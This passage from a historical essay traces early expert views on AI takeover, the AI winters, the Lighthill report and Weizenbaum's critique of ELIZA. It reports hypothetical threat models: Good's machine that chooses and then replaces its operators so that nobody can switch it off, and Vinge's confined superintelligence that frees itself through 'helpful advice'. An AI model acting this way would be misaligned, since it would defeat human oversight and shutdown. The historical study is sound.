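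The two main results also bear on the advice to wait. About two thirds of the respondents thought human-level AI was fifty or more years away, and about half of those who answered the question on takeover saw a serious risk. If the same people answered both questions, at least a sixth of them saw a serious risk of takeover even though they thought human-level AI was that far away.

The poll has serious limits:

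- Nobody knows how the sixty-seven were chosen. Powell writes that Michie distributed the questionnaire he had used at Villa Serbelloni, but AI Impacts finds it unclear whether he ran the poll at all.
- Michie did not say how many people answered the question on takeover. Suppose forty did, and twenty of them saw a serious risk. If the other twenty-seven kept silent because they thought the question was silly, the true share was about 30 per cent.
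- "Substantial" could mean one chance in ten or one in two, and "ultimate" sets no date.
- "Takeover" could mean that machines seize control or that people slowly give it up, as in Michie's city.

Michie called the answers samples of "subjective opinion". Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, describes the poll as by far the earliest expert survey of its kind, so there are no earlier results to compare them with. Even so, the poll would have to be very unreliable for its answers to be consistent with a consensus that takeover was fantasy. Readers who knew only the confident reassurances published by Samuel, Simon and McCarthy would not have guessed that a sizeable minority of the field, perhaps half, disagreed.

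Another survey, *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), came out that August at an international AI conference at Stanford. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of the whole group's answers and then revise their own. The researchers, who worked at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, were mainly interested in which applications of AI were plausible and what effects they might have. Powell notes the paper's "strong mood of optimism". The relevant table appears to report the same poll as Michie's, so the paper is not an independent check on the takeover answers. Michie liked the paper enough to make it the only preliminary reading for a course he proposed at Edinburgh on the philosophy and social implications of machine intelligence.

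### Good's argument that it was not too early

Good had already answered the advice to wait. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, an article for an environmental journal, Good (1970) repeated his forecast that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He argued that even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon was small, its effects would be so enormous, for good or ill, that it was "not too early" to consider it (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

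McCarthy argued for waiting because people would know more later. Good objected that they could lose a great deal if the machine arrived before then. Someone can accept both arguments and conclude that governments should postpone detailed rules while a few people work on the problem now. An association of the kind Good proposed would have suited that work, which would have cost very little.

Good also had a reason of his own for not relying on the power switch. Wiener had doubted that operators would know when to use it, while Good thought the machine might influence who they were:

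1. The machine recommends people to operate it, and recommends paying them well.
2. It picks older men, who do not worry about losing their jobs.
3. It replaces them with robots, so that nobody is left to switch it off.
4. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later imprisoned or executed if necessary.

The first two recommendations look like ordinary good management, and the owners might accept them without suspicion. The sequence assumes that the machine wants to stay switched on, and Good did not explain why it would. But he at least identified the right thing to study when he concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

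He took a strange view of the worst outcome, in which machines took over and people died out. He wrote that a society of unconscious machines would be pointless because nobody would be there to take an interest in it. He gave such a world a value of zero, and put the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery below zero.

Nothing came of the association in the following decade. Readers seem to have been more interested in the article's inadvertent disclosures about secret wartime code-breaking machines. By 1982 Good was suggesting, much as McCarthy had, that people might first build an ultraintelligent machine and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems of making a machine ethical.

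Good later became much gloomier. The film-maker James Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers gave Good an award in 1998 and asked him for a biographical note. In the note, Good recalled opening his 1965 paper by saying that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition made a machine takeover impossible to stop, and compared people to lemmings. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat found it only after Good's death, among papers that Good's former assistant gave him.

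### Fredkin's colleagues

Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, told McCorduck in an interview for her 1979 history that machines would eventually have "independent goals" whatever people did, though he allowed that there might be a way to postpone or even avoid this. He thought it would be very hard to keep a machine as a slave if it were a million times smarter than its owner. Wiener had made much the same comparison, and neither man explained where the machine's own goals would come from.

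He was more original about speed. He imagined a person interrupting two machines, Sam and George, to ask Sam what they are discussing. Before the person has finished the question, Sam has said more to George than all the people who ever lived have said. Sam can only reply, "Things in general". This is a problem for McCarthy's plan to have machines explain the consequences of their advice, because any explanation short enough for a person to follow would leave out nearly everything.

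Fredkin also objected to McCarthy directly. Asking a machine what to do assumes that the good guys have it first, and he did not think they necessarily would. He noted that a five-dollar machine was now better than one that had cost five million twenty years earlier, which, taken literally, means the price had halved about once a year. Soon, he thought, a paper boy could afford the hardware, and a lone genius might develop AI in private, where no government could license or even detect it. Once a machine became intelligent, it might improve as much within hours as human society had in tens of thousands of years, so a single laboratory, such as Stanford's, could suddenly have immense power. Fredkin was right about falling prices, but the most capable systems today come from organisations that can spend far more than most individuals could.

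His solution was to keep working on AI. He argued that somebody would build it anyway, and that society would need AI of its own to find out who was doing it. The weakness of this argument is that everyone who believes it will hurry to build AI, including the people he feared.

Fredkin said he could not persuade anyone else in the field to worry in this way, and that his colleagues became annoyed when he raised the subject. Some told him to wait until it was more obvious that AI was coming, but he thought it would be too late by then. Others agreed with him but said it would be "a great disservice to the world" to mention it. This is one man's complaint to an interviewer, but if researchers who saw a risk did think it irresponsible or embarrassing to say so, they would have reported a worry in Michie's poll that they hardly mentioned in their publications.

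### Minsky's afterword and its readers

Minsky was an exception to that silence. He told McCorduck that a certain number of people should be worrying about whether AI would one day be a huge disaster or one of the best events in the universe. He thought somebody might turn out to be the only person able to help with a disaster decades away, and so ought to prepare for it. This argument for starting early did not depend on predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

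Minsky's afterword to *True Names* is usually dated to 1984, but Muehlhauser, in *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*, traces the original to 1983. Besides the danger from careless design, Minsky described a risk of self-deception. People like to think that they have clear wishes and only find them hard to express. Minsky denied that anyone has such pure wishes, so a better way of giving instructions would not solve the problem. He expected that someone granted three wishes by a genie would first ask it what he wanted most. A person who asked a machine the same question would be letting it choose his goals as well as do his work.

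Wiener advised people to check the purpose they put into a machine, but if Minsky was right, they may have no settled purpose to check it against.

The afterword reached a public that was mostly interested in the shared electronic world of Vinge's story, where a community of computer outlaws is pitted against government agents and a mysterious artificial intelligence called the Mailman. The historian Janet Abbate writes in *True Risks?* that the story inspired a generation of computer scientists to think in new ways about life online. She quotes the virtual-reality pioneer Mark Pesce, who credited Vinge with giving "the geeks" a vision of that world and a plan for building it.

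### Moravec and Vinge

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to displace people and thought this was no reason to stop. In *Mind Children* (1988), whose title presents the machines as humanity's offspring, he admitted that they "threaten our existence", since machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition. But he argued that people had very little choice about rushing to build them if human culture was to remain viable. Sooner or later, he wrote, a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit the earth or the sun will expand. A larger and more capable culture copes better with such events, and because the worst ones are rare, he concluded that a culture that grows fast enough has a finite chance of surviving forever.

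The last claim sounds odd but is mathematically sound. Suppose a culture has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed in every century. It survives fifty centuries with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent, and its chances keep falling towards zero. If growth halves the danger each century, the probability of surviving forever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, which settles at about 81 per cent. (The figures are invented.)

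Moravec's argument for growth gives little reason to rush. An asteroid big enough to end civilisation hits Earth less than once in a hundred thousand years, and the sun will last for billions. Waiting a century to make the machines safer would add almost nothing to those risks, while rushing would add a new one immediately. In Moravec's account, a culture survives that machines could carry on without any people, so readers who care about the people need a further reason to welcome it. Penrose, reviewing Moravec's book in 1990, challenged its assumption that a computer could have a mind at all. Like Dreyfus, he disputed the forecast before considering whether anybody should want it to come true.

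Vinge (1993), who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era" would end shortly afterwards. In his paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he asked whether this could be avoided and, if not, whether people could guide events so as to survive. He named von Neumann and Good as forerunners. The mathematician Stan Ulam had recalled von Neumann speaking of an approaching "singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary technical progress in mind, and he reserved the word for the arrival of intelligence greater than human.

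He also argued that locking such a machine up would not work. He asked his audience to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten minutes of a master's time would give the prisoner about nineteen years to plan what to say next. Over years of his own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. This depends on the masters following the advice, and they would be fairly safe if they ignored all of it. But then they would have no use for the machine, since people build such machines for their advice.

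Vinge was best known for his fiction, which made it easy to treat his forecast as fiction too. In the magazine profile *Singular Visionary*, Kelly introduced him as a "Scifi master/math nerd" who believed that machines were about to rule people as people had ruled animals. In his paper, Vinge had been less certain of the outcome and had devoted much of the discussion to whether people could still influence it.

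## Failed forecasts and the AI winters

McCarthy could advise waiting because he refused to predict when human-level AI would come. Other founders of the field gave dates, and the first of these passed in the late 1960s. Funders lost patience with AI in the mid-1970s and again from the late 1980s, periods that researchers call AI winters. The missed dates gave people a new reason to ignore talk of machine takeover, which now sounded like one more extravagant claim about computers.

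### What the founders predicted

In a 1957 talk, which he and Newell published the next year, Simon forecast that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value". He added, without giving a date, that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Ten years later, the best chess program played at the level of a modest club player.

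Herbert Simon's most quoted forecast is that "machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man ...". Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in *The Shape of Automation*. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, traces it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as driving earth-moving machines over rough ground. But someone can have a comparative advantage in a job even if others do every job better. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because her time is worth more in court. Simon could therefore expect machines to be able to do every job and people to go on doing some of them. The plain reading of his forecast is probably right, and on that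 reading it was wrong whether the twenty years ended in 1980 or 1985.

In 1961 Marvin Minsky said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky comes from Darrach's 1970 article in *Life* magazine. Darrach quotes him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Within months of beginning to educate itself, the machine would have "incalculable" powers. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a Stanford researcher who had spent much time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were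 imaginary or out of context. Muehlhauser adds that Darrach called Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Stanford's robot Shakey, which could barely manage a straight corridor, could explore the moon alone for months.

Minsky later recalled that he had really agreed with McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine might take anything from four to four hundred years. The earliest version of McCarthy's remark that Muehlhauser could find is from 1977, but McCarthy had written much the same in a letter to Michie in April 1972. Even that is too late to show what Minsky believed in 1970. The *Life* forecast is poor evidence of his views, and so is the remark about controlling such machines that the same article attributes to him, because both depend on Darrach's reporting.

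Good, who gave the clearest warning, also made some of the boldest forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about thirteen to thirty years. In 1962 he predicted an explosion of machine-made science in 1978. By 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. His argument that such a machine would be dangerous did not depend on these dates, but readers who watched them slip had a reason to trust him less.

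### How typical the optimists were

Muehlhauser checked the common view that early AI was one long episode of hype. He dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973 and thinks people often exaggerate it. The great majority of early papers gave no forecast, and most respondents to Michie's 1972 poll were more cautious than Simon.

The optimists did not persuade everyone. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who said he was no expert on computers, described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a 1954 computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Shannon, who had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, placed himself a little closer to the optimists than Pierce was. At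 the panel he suggested the new type of computer that Dreyfus later cited, and he warned that people might find it very difficult to invent.

Many of the optimists based their forecasts on the belief that a program able to play chess really well would contain most of what thinking required. They also expected progress to continue at the pace of the quick early successes. McCarthy gave a more specific explanation in 1973. He said the inventors of general methods such as the General Problem Solver had believed that any kind of knowledge would fit their scheme, and had published forecast dates on that assumption. If they had been right about the scheme, he wrote, they might have been right about the dates.

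Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the optimists after a few hours of reading, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after a week of it. He admits that this is a guess made with hindsight. But his evidence shows that a sceptical view was available at the time from people at least as eminent as Simon and Minsky.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation was the first field to collapse. American military and intelligence agencies had funded it because they wanted to read Russian science. The earliest programs looked up each word in a dictionary and printed the equivalents. Many words have several meanings and languages order words differently, so somebody had to correct the output. In 1964 the agencies set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by Pierce.

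ALPAC reported in 1966 that nobody had yet produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". It found that a human translator was faster, more accurate and cheaper than a machine whose work a person had to correct. The government had spent about $20 million by then, and according to Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, it went on to cancel all its funding for translation projects. Private work continued, and *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012) traces a translation service still in use that year to a company founded in 1968.

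The committee had asked whether the money was buying cheaper translations, and it had good evidence for its answer. The failure soon became a joke about computers in general. In the best-known version, a program translates "the spirit is willing but the flesh is weak" into Russian and back, and produces "the vodka is strong but the meat is rotten". The story spread far more widely than the report, although the historian John Hutchins has shown that it is untrue.

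### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

When Michie held his meeting at Villa Serbelloni, he was expecting a review of AI by Lighthill. The Science Research Council, which paid for most university research in Britain, had commissioned it to get an outsider's opinion, partly because of quarrels in Edinburgh's AI department. Lighthill spent two months on the review, and the council published it in 1973 with several replies. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces the review and the replies. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but he was scathing about the research between them, which he called "building robots". This middle category included most attempts at general intelligence.

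His main technical argument was that researchers had failed to allow for the "combinatorial explosion", the way in which the number of possible combinations outruns the number of things to combine. Suppose that a program knows 1,000 facts and has to find the few that together answer a question. If it tries every combination, at a million a second, the work grows like this:

| Facts needed for the answer | Combinations to try | Time |
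|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | half a second |
| 3 | 166 million | under 3 minutes |
| 4 | 41 billion | 11½ hours |
| 5 | 8.25 trillion | 95 days |
| 6 | 1,370 trillion | 43 years |

A computer a hundred times faster would still need about five months for the last row, so it could not handle six facts in the time the old machine needed for five. Lighthill therefore expected the combinatorial explosion to cancel out improvements in hardware. But if the program can first narrow the facts to twenty, there are only 38,760 ways to choose six, and checking them takes a twenty-fifth of a second. Lighthill argued that programs succeeded when people had supplied detailed knowledge of the subject to guide the search, so the intelligence was human and a method that worked in chess would not carry over to chemistry.

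In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy answered that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that much of their work was finding ways to reduce it. "Lighthill had his shot at AI and missed", he wrote. He thought Lighthill's report had no place for the field's main aim, the study of problem solving in its own right, whether by people or machines. But he conceded that a good deal was wrong with AI, including papers that announced a computer's latest feat without explaining how the program did it. He also mentioned a £250 bet, which he later lost, on chess programs improving by 1978.

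Lighthill was right that general search could not overcome the combinatorial explosion. He had less reason to assume that people would always have to supply a program's knowledge by hand, since Samuel's checkers program had already learned some of its own. He wrote that recognising handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", but by the 1990s neural networks were reading the figures on bank cheques. His longer-term forecast was more accurate. He reported that most people who studied the subject thought it unrealistic to expect a general learning system with a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century, and none appeared.

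Lighthill also used the failed forecasts as a reason to doubt new ones. Scientists whom he called able and respected had written to him of "awe-inspiring" possibilities, with machines exceeding human intelligence by the year 2000. He advised readers to compare such claims with how earlier ones had turned out. He did not name his correspondents, though Good was among the people he consulted. He then ruled out speculation about anything after the end of the century as too uncertain to mention. This was a sensible limit for a council deciding on grants, but it kept takeover out of the most influential British document on AI, because Lighthill thought the necessary machines would not exist by then.

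He came close to discussing machine takeover once, when he listed the long-term aims of automation. One aim was programs that would make economic plans, and he remarked that there would always be "serious difficulties" in establishing that such a program's decisions were acceptable. He ended the sentence with an exclamation mark and went on to the next aim, though Wiener had spent most of an article on that difficulty.

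The report caused what Chilton Computing calls a massive loss of confidence among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. The government ended support for AI at all but two universities. Michie was one of those who wrote a reply, but it did not save his funding.

### The American cuts

American AI researchers depended heavily on money from the Defense Department's research agency, known as DARPA from 1972. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required the department to fund only research connected with a military purpose. Open-ended AI research was hard to defend under that rule, so laboratories had to promise applications.

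DARPA's speech understanding programme ran for five years from 1971 and cost about $15 million. By the end, Harpy, a system at Carnegie Mellon University, met the target of recognising about a thousand words, but only when speakers kept to a small set of sentence patterns that its designers had prepared. It was therefore not much use to an officer who wanted to speak normally to a computer. DARPA did not fund the follow-up that the researchers had expected.

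Historians disagree about how severe this first winter was. Some date it from about 1973, when DARPA's spending fell. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in his history of the field, calls the decade from 1975 "boomtimes" because the promise of applications kept total funding up. Both accounts could be right if money moved from general research to practical systems. Danny Hillis, later a designer of supercomputers, remembered that MIT's AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he was a first-year student in 1974. When he returned a few years later as a graduate student, the problems looked harder, because methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems.

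### Expert systems and Lisp machines

Expert systems brought the money back. A programmer interviewed a specialist and turned what the specialist knew into rules, such as "if the order includes this disk drive, add that cable". Digital Equipment Corporation used a system called R1 to work out which parts each customer's computer needed, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical firm DuPont had 100 such systems in use. The Japanese government announced a ten-year project in 1981 to build intelligent "Fifth Generation" computers, and DARPA followed in 1983 with its Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion over a decade. Muehlhauser quotes an estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

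Expert systems then proved expensive to maintain, because every change in the business meant changing the rules, and each new rule could interfere with old ones. R1 grew to more than 6,000 rules, about half of which changed every year. It also had no common sense to apply to cases its rules didn't cover.

Hardware was the other problem. Most of these programs used Lisp, which McCarthy had invented, and ordinary computers ran it slowly, so several companies sold special Lisp machines for tens of thousands of dollars each. By 1987 general-purpose workstations ran Lisp about as well for much less, and the Lisp machine market, which had been worth perhaps half a billion dollars a year, collapsed. That year a new head of DARPA's computing office also cut its spending on AI. Japan ended its project in 1992, after spending about $400 million, without producing the machines it had described.

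Muehlhauser concludes that the enthusiasm of the 1980s was mostly about profitable, narrow programs and had little to do with human-level AI. Businesses that overpaid for Lisp machines learned nothing about whether a machine could ever equal a person. But because companies had sold these products as artificial intelligence, people came to associate the disappointment with the term.

### An embarrassing aim

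Some researchers saw this coming. In August 1984, at the height of the boom, the main American AI conference held a panel that was later published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale asked the audience to imagine that within five years the government projects had failed, companies had lost interest and funding for the whole field had dried up. Researchers would then rush to rename their projects. He did not think this very likely, but much of it happened on roughly his timetable.

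Roger Schank, also of Yale, admitted that a colleague had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years, but he had not. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, had told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money was scarce, researchers found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built R1, told the panel that customers with false hopes would become better informed and continue paying. He was wrong that they would continue paying, though many firms did keep their rule-based programs and came to regard them as ordinary software.

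The renaming of AI had begun before the second winter. When the British government returned to AI in 1982, it funded "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" as part of a £350 million computing programme. Markoff reported in 2005 that at the field's low point some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like dreamers. Drew McDermott had written in 1976 that AI had "always been on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Researchers worried about their respectability were unlikely to volunteer opinions about machine takeover.

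Human-level AI became an embarrassing goal. Only three of the dated forecasts of it that Muehlhauser examined come from between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. Nilsson wrote in 1995 that AI researchers had turned from general problem solvers to expert programs during the 1970s, partly because the general problem was "very hard". The title of his 2005 article, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", reflects the response the goal had come to provoke. He argued for taking it up again and proposed measuring progress by the share of paid human jobs that machines could do. MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) reported that Minsky and other AI veterans still deplored the decades of narrow work.

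One speaker at the 1984 panel, the *Science* journalist Mitchell Waldrop, asked for a discussion of danger. He had just come from a seminar run by Asimov, where members of the public had talked about computers, and he found their fears as strong as their hopes. They feared surveillance, losing their jobs and becoming cogs in a machine. He told the researchers that it was pointless to dismiss these fears as neurotic, and that they should "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue", as physicists were expected to do with arms control. None of the four speakers after him took up the suggestion. Schank said that it made no difference what the general public believed. Waldrop himself was talking mainly about unemployment and did not raise the possibility of takeover.

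It is unclear how much of the silence about takeover the winters caused. Samuel and McCarthy had explained why they discounted it before the first winter, and Minsky and Moravec published their warnings between the first and the second. But a researcher who could not mention human-level AI without losing credibility had no natural occasion to discuss what it might do.

### Two inferences

People who dismissed the danger because of the failed forecasts first inferred that human-level AI was far off, and then inferred from this that the danger was not real.

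The failure of early forecasts is a reason to doubt that human-level AI will ever arrive, but a weaker one than it seems. Suppose that in 1950 someone gives it a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each of the next eight decades and a 20 per cent chance of never arriving. By 1990, four decades have passed without it, and the remaining possibilities add up to 60 per cent. The chance that it never arrives has risen from 20 per cent to a third (20 out of 60), but the chance that it arrives in the next decade has also risen, from 10 per cent to about 17 per cent (10 out of 60).

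The example assumes that her original numbers were sensible, but the failures also showed that the problem was harder than the founders had thought, which is a good reason to lower the chances for the coming decades. How far to lower them depends on why the forecasts failed. If McCarthy was right that the founders had relied on the wrong general method, their failure was strong evidence against that method and much weaker evidence about the next one. By 1990 the evidence justified great uncertainty about the date, but people often treated it as a reason to be confident in a late one.

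Even if machine takeover was far off, it did not follow that the question could be dismissed. In a 1963 magazine article, Shannon asked what people would do if machines became smarter than they were and started to take over. Judging by the machines of the day, he answered that "this bridge is a long way in the future" and that perhaps nobody would ever have to cross it. This forecast was sound, and better than Simon's, but it only addressed when people might face the problem. It left open what they would do and how much harm a takeover could cause.

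The danger of machine takeover deserves less effort now if it is far off, and someone who said only that other problems were more urgent would not be confusing when a takeover might happen with whether it would. Turing kept the two questions apart in 1951, when he allowed up to a thousand years for machines to take control and still expected them to do it. Keeping them apart became harder after 1973, because the people who warned about intelligent machines were often the ones known for predicting them, and a listener could discount both claims together.

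*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, again separated the question of when AI would succeed from the question of what would follow. It became the standard university textbook, and its closing section is headed "What if we do succeed?" Russell and Norvig took the idea from David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*, in which a young man confuses a panel of literary theorists by asking them what would follow if they were right. AI researchers, they wrote, could be just as confused by the same question. The section touches on good and bad outcomes without reaching a firm conclusion, as Russell later acknowledged. Because the question assumes success, a student who thought human-level AI was centuries away could not answer it by giving a date.

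## Weizenbaum and the critics who located the danger in people

Some critics worried about the computers already in use, so AI researchers' missed forecasts did not weaken their case. The best known, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, thought the danger lay in what people would hand over to machines and in what they would come to believe about themselves as they did so. Neither depended on human-level AI. Weizenbaum had left Berlin with his Jewish family in 1936 and had helped build an early banking computer before he joined MIT. His doubts about the field began with a program he had written.

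### How ELIZA held a conversation

ELIZA carried on a typed conversation without knowing anything about the world. To explain it, Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, imagined a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" and understands only "I am". Wishing to seem sympathetic, he asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The program does much the same. If the user types "It seems that you hate me", it takes these steps:

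1. It looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords and finds "you". When a sentence contains several keywords, it prefers the one to which the programmer gave the highest rank.
2. It tries the templates listed under that keyword. One of them is (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. This fits, and divides the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. It takes a reply pattern that belongs to the template, WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU, and puts the third part of the sentence where the 3 is. The typewriter prints "What makes you think I hate you".

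Without the final "me", this template would fail, and ELIZA would try others, ending with (0 YOU 0), which fits any sentence containing "you". If it found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or went back to something the user had typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user mentions that her boyfriend made her come there, and much later types "Bullies". ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. The program was only reusing a stored remark because it had nothing else to print, though the question looks like a therapist's insight.

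Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can reply "Tell me about boats" to a patient who mentions a boat ride without seeming ignorant of boats. The patient assumes that he has a reason for asking and reads understanding into the reply. Weizenbaum published the program's rules partly to dispel the illusion that it understood its users, expecting that readers who saw the rules would think "I could have written that" and stop regarding the program as intelligent.

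Many users went on confiding in ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. He wrote later that a short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". "Delusional" is too strong for his secretary, since a person can want privacy for a diary without believing that it understands her. But her request does show that she treated the conversation as private even though she knew he had written the program.

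Psychiatrists alarmed Weizenbaum more. The Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* describes Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who was concerned about patients in state hospitals and hoped to improve therapy by automating it. In 1966 Colby and two colleagues suggested that a computer system could handle "several hundred patients an hour". Weizenbaum wondered how a psychiatrist who proposed this could view his own treatment of patients. He reasoned that such a psychiatrist must already see himself as a processor of information if he thought a parody of one interviewing technique captured something essential about therapy.

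### Deciding and choosing

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished between deciding and choosing. Deciding means working out an answer by rules, and a computer can do it. Choosing requires judgment, which draws on a person's experience and values and can weigh things that have no common measure. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Once the doctors have agreed how many points to give for age, tissue match and time on the waiting list, a computer can decide who gets the kidney by adding up the points. But the doctors need judgment to choose whether it should matter that one patient has three young children.

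The distinction is hard to defend as a claim about what computers can do, because a program trained on a hospital committee's past choices might agree with the committee as often as its members agree with one another. But Weizenbaum's main claim was that people ought not to give computers some tasks, whether or not computers could do them. When McCarthy accused him of denying that machines could reason as powerfully as people, Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, pointed to a passage in the book where he had written that he could see no bound to the intelligence a computer might in principle reach. He thought a computer would learn about the world differently from a child, so its intelligence would always be "alien" to some human concerns.

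Weizenbaum therefore rejected Dreyfus's reassurance. A machine of unlimited intelligence that is always alien to human concerns is close to what had worried Wiener and Good. Weizenbaum argued that people should refuse to give such a machine any task that demands wisdom, but he did not ask what it might do on its own.

Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford researcher who worked on expert systems, reduced the book to three steps. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, gave them roughly as follows:

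1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience does not fit into language.
3. So it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and sympathy with them.

Buchanan's objection to the first step was that people sometimes want anonymous treatment, as voters do when officials count their ballots. The third step has a bigger gap, because it assumes that somebody who sees the whole person will do the job if a computer does not. Colby was thinking of hospitals where nobody like that would do it.

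### The quarrel over machine therapy

McCarthy called his review "An Unreasonable Book". He accepted that some tasks are wrong, but thought they were wrong for people and computers alike. He did not count psychotherapy among them, and saw no objection to a program that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that a lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, while harming the patient and perhaps the surgeon. He feared that patients treated by a machine would learn to see themselves as objects.

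McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, thought work on a computer therapist premature until people understood the mind better, so he and Weizenbaum agreed that nobody should use one yet. But McCarthy wanted to test any future program for benefits and side effects, as doctors test a drug, and he would not call a lobotomy a cure if it destroyed essential parts of someone's personality. Weizenbaum thought computer therapy wrong in itself. Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, was closer to McCarthy and thought a computer psychiatrist or judge unsuitable on technical rather than moral grounds. On that view, a good enough program would remove the objection.

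Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of test that McCarthy wanted in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They gave a chatbot called Therabot to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders, and put the rest on a waiting list. After eight weeks, those with depression who had used the chatbot reported that their symptoms had fallen by about half on average, a bigger improvement than in the waiting-list group. This counts against Weizenbaum's belief that no such system could cure people "in any reasonable sense". However, the trial was short, staff monitored the conversations, and a waiting list is a weak comparison. The trial also did not measure what he feared most, a slow change in how people think of themselves.

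McCarthy also rejected the idea that a computer's experience must leave it unable to understand people. He pointed out that people who are deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. This is a good reply to the claim that understanding depends on a particular sense, but Weizenbaum's point was about having a human body and a family, which a deaf and blind child still has.

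Weizenbaum had called some research, such as coupling an animal's brain to a computer, "obscene", and had urged scientists to give up projects with irreversible side effects that they could not entirely foresee. In his review, McCarthy also argued that such vehement and vague language would invite officials to ban whatever they disliked. Buchanan added that almost any interesting research has side effects that nobody can foresee. He was not reassured by Weizenbaum's appeal to each scientist's "inner voice", because other people cannot hear it.

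Weizenbaum's strongest case for refusing on principle came from the Vietnam War. The University of St Andrews lecture *Computer Power and Human Reason*, on his book of the same name, singles out his example of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing. They thought moral opposition was not enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as an alternative. Because they had limited themselves to arguments that the Pentagon would accept, they became designers of another weapon. A moral protest might not have had more effect, but it would not have added the mines.

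The dispute was bad-tempered on both sides. McCarthy linked the book to the "new left", and Weizenbaum compared this with calling people "commies". When *Physics Today* printed a review by McCarthy, a reader complained in the journal's *Book-review complaint* (1977) that this was "letting the wolf tend the sheep". McCarthy was right, though, that the book was hard to pin down. The historian Sarasin (2022), rereading it more than forty years later, also found it sweeping and contradictory. In a review that Powell quotes, Michie dismissed the book as "demagogy" and declared his faith that reason and technology were on balance forces for good. Yet he had put an earlier paper by Weizenbaum on the reading list for Villa Serbelloni, next to Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine.

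### Programs that nobody understands

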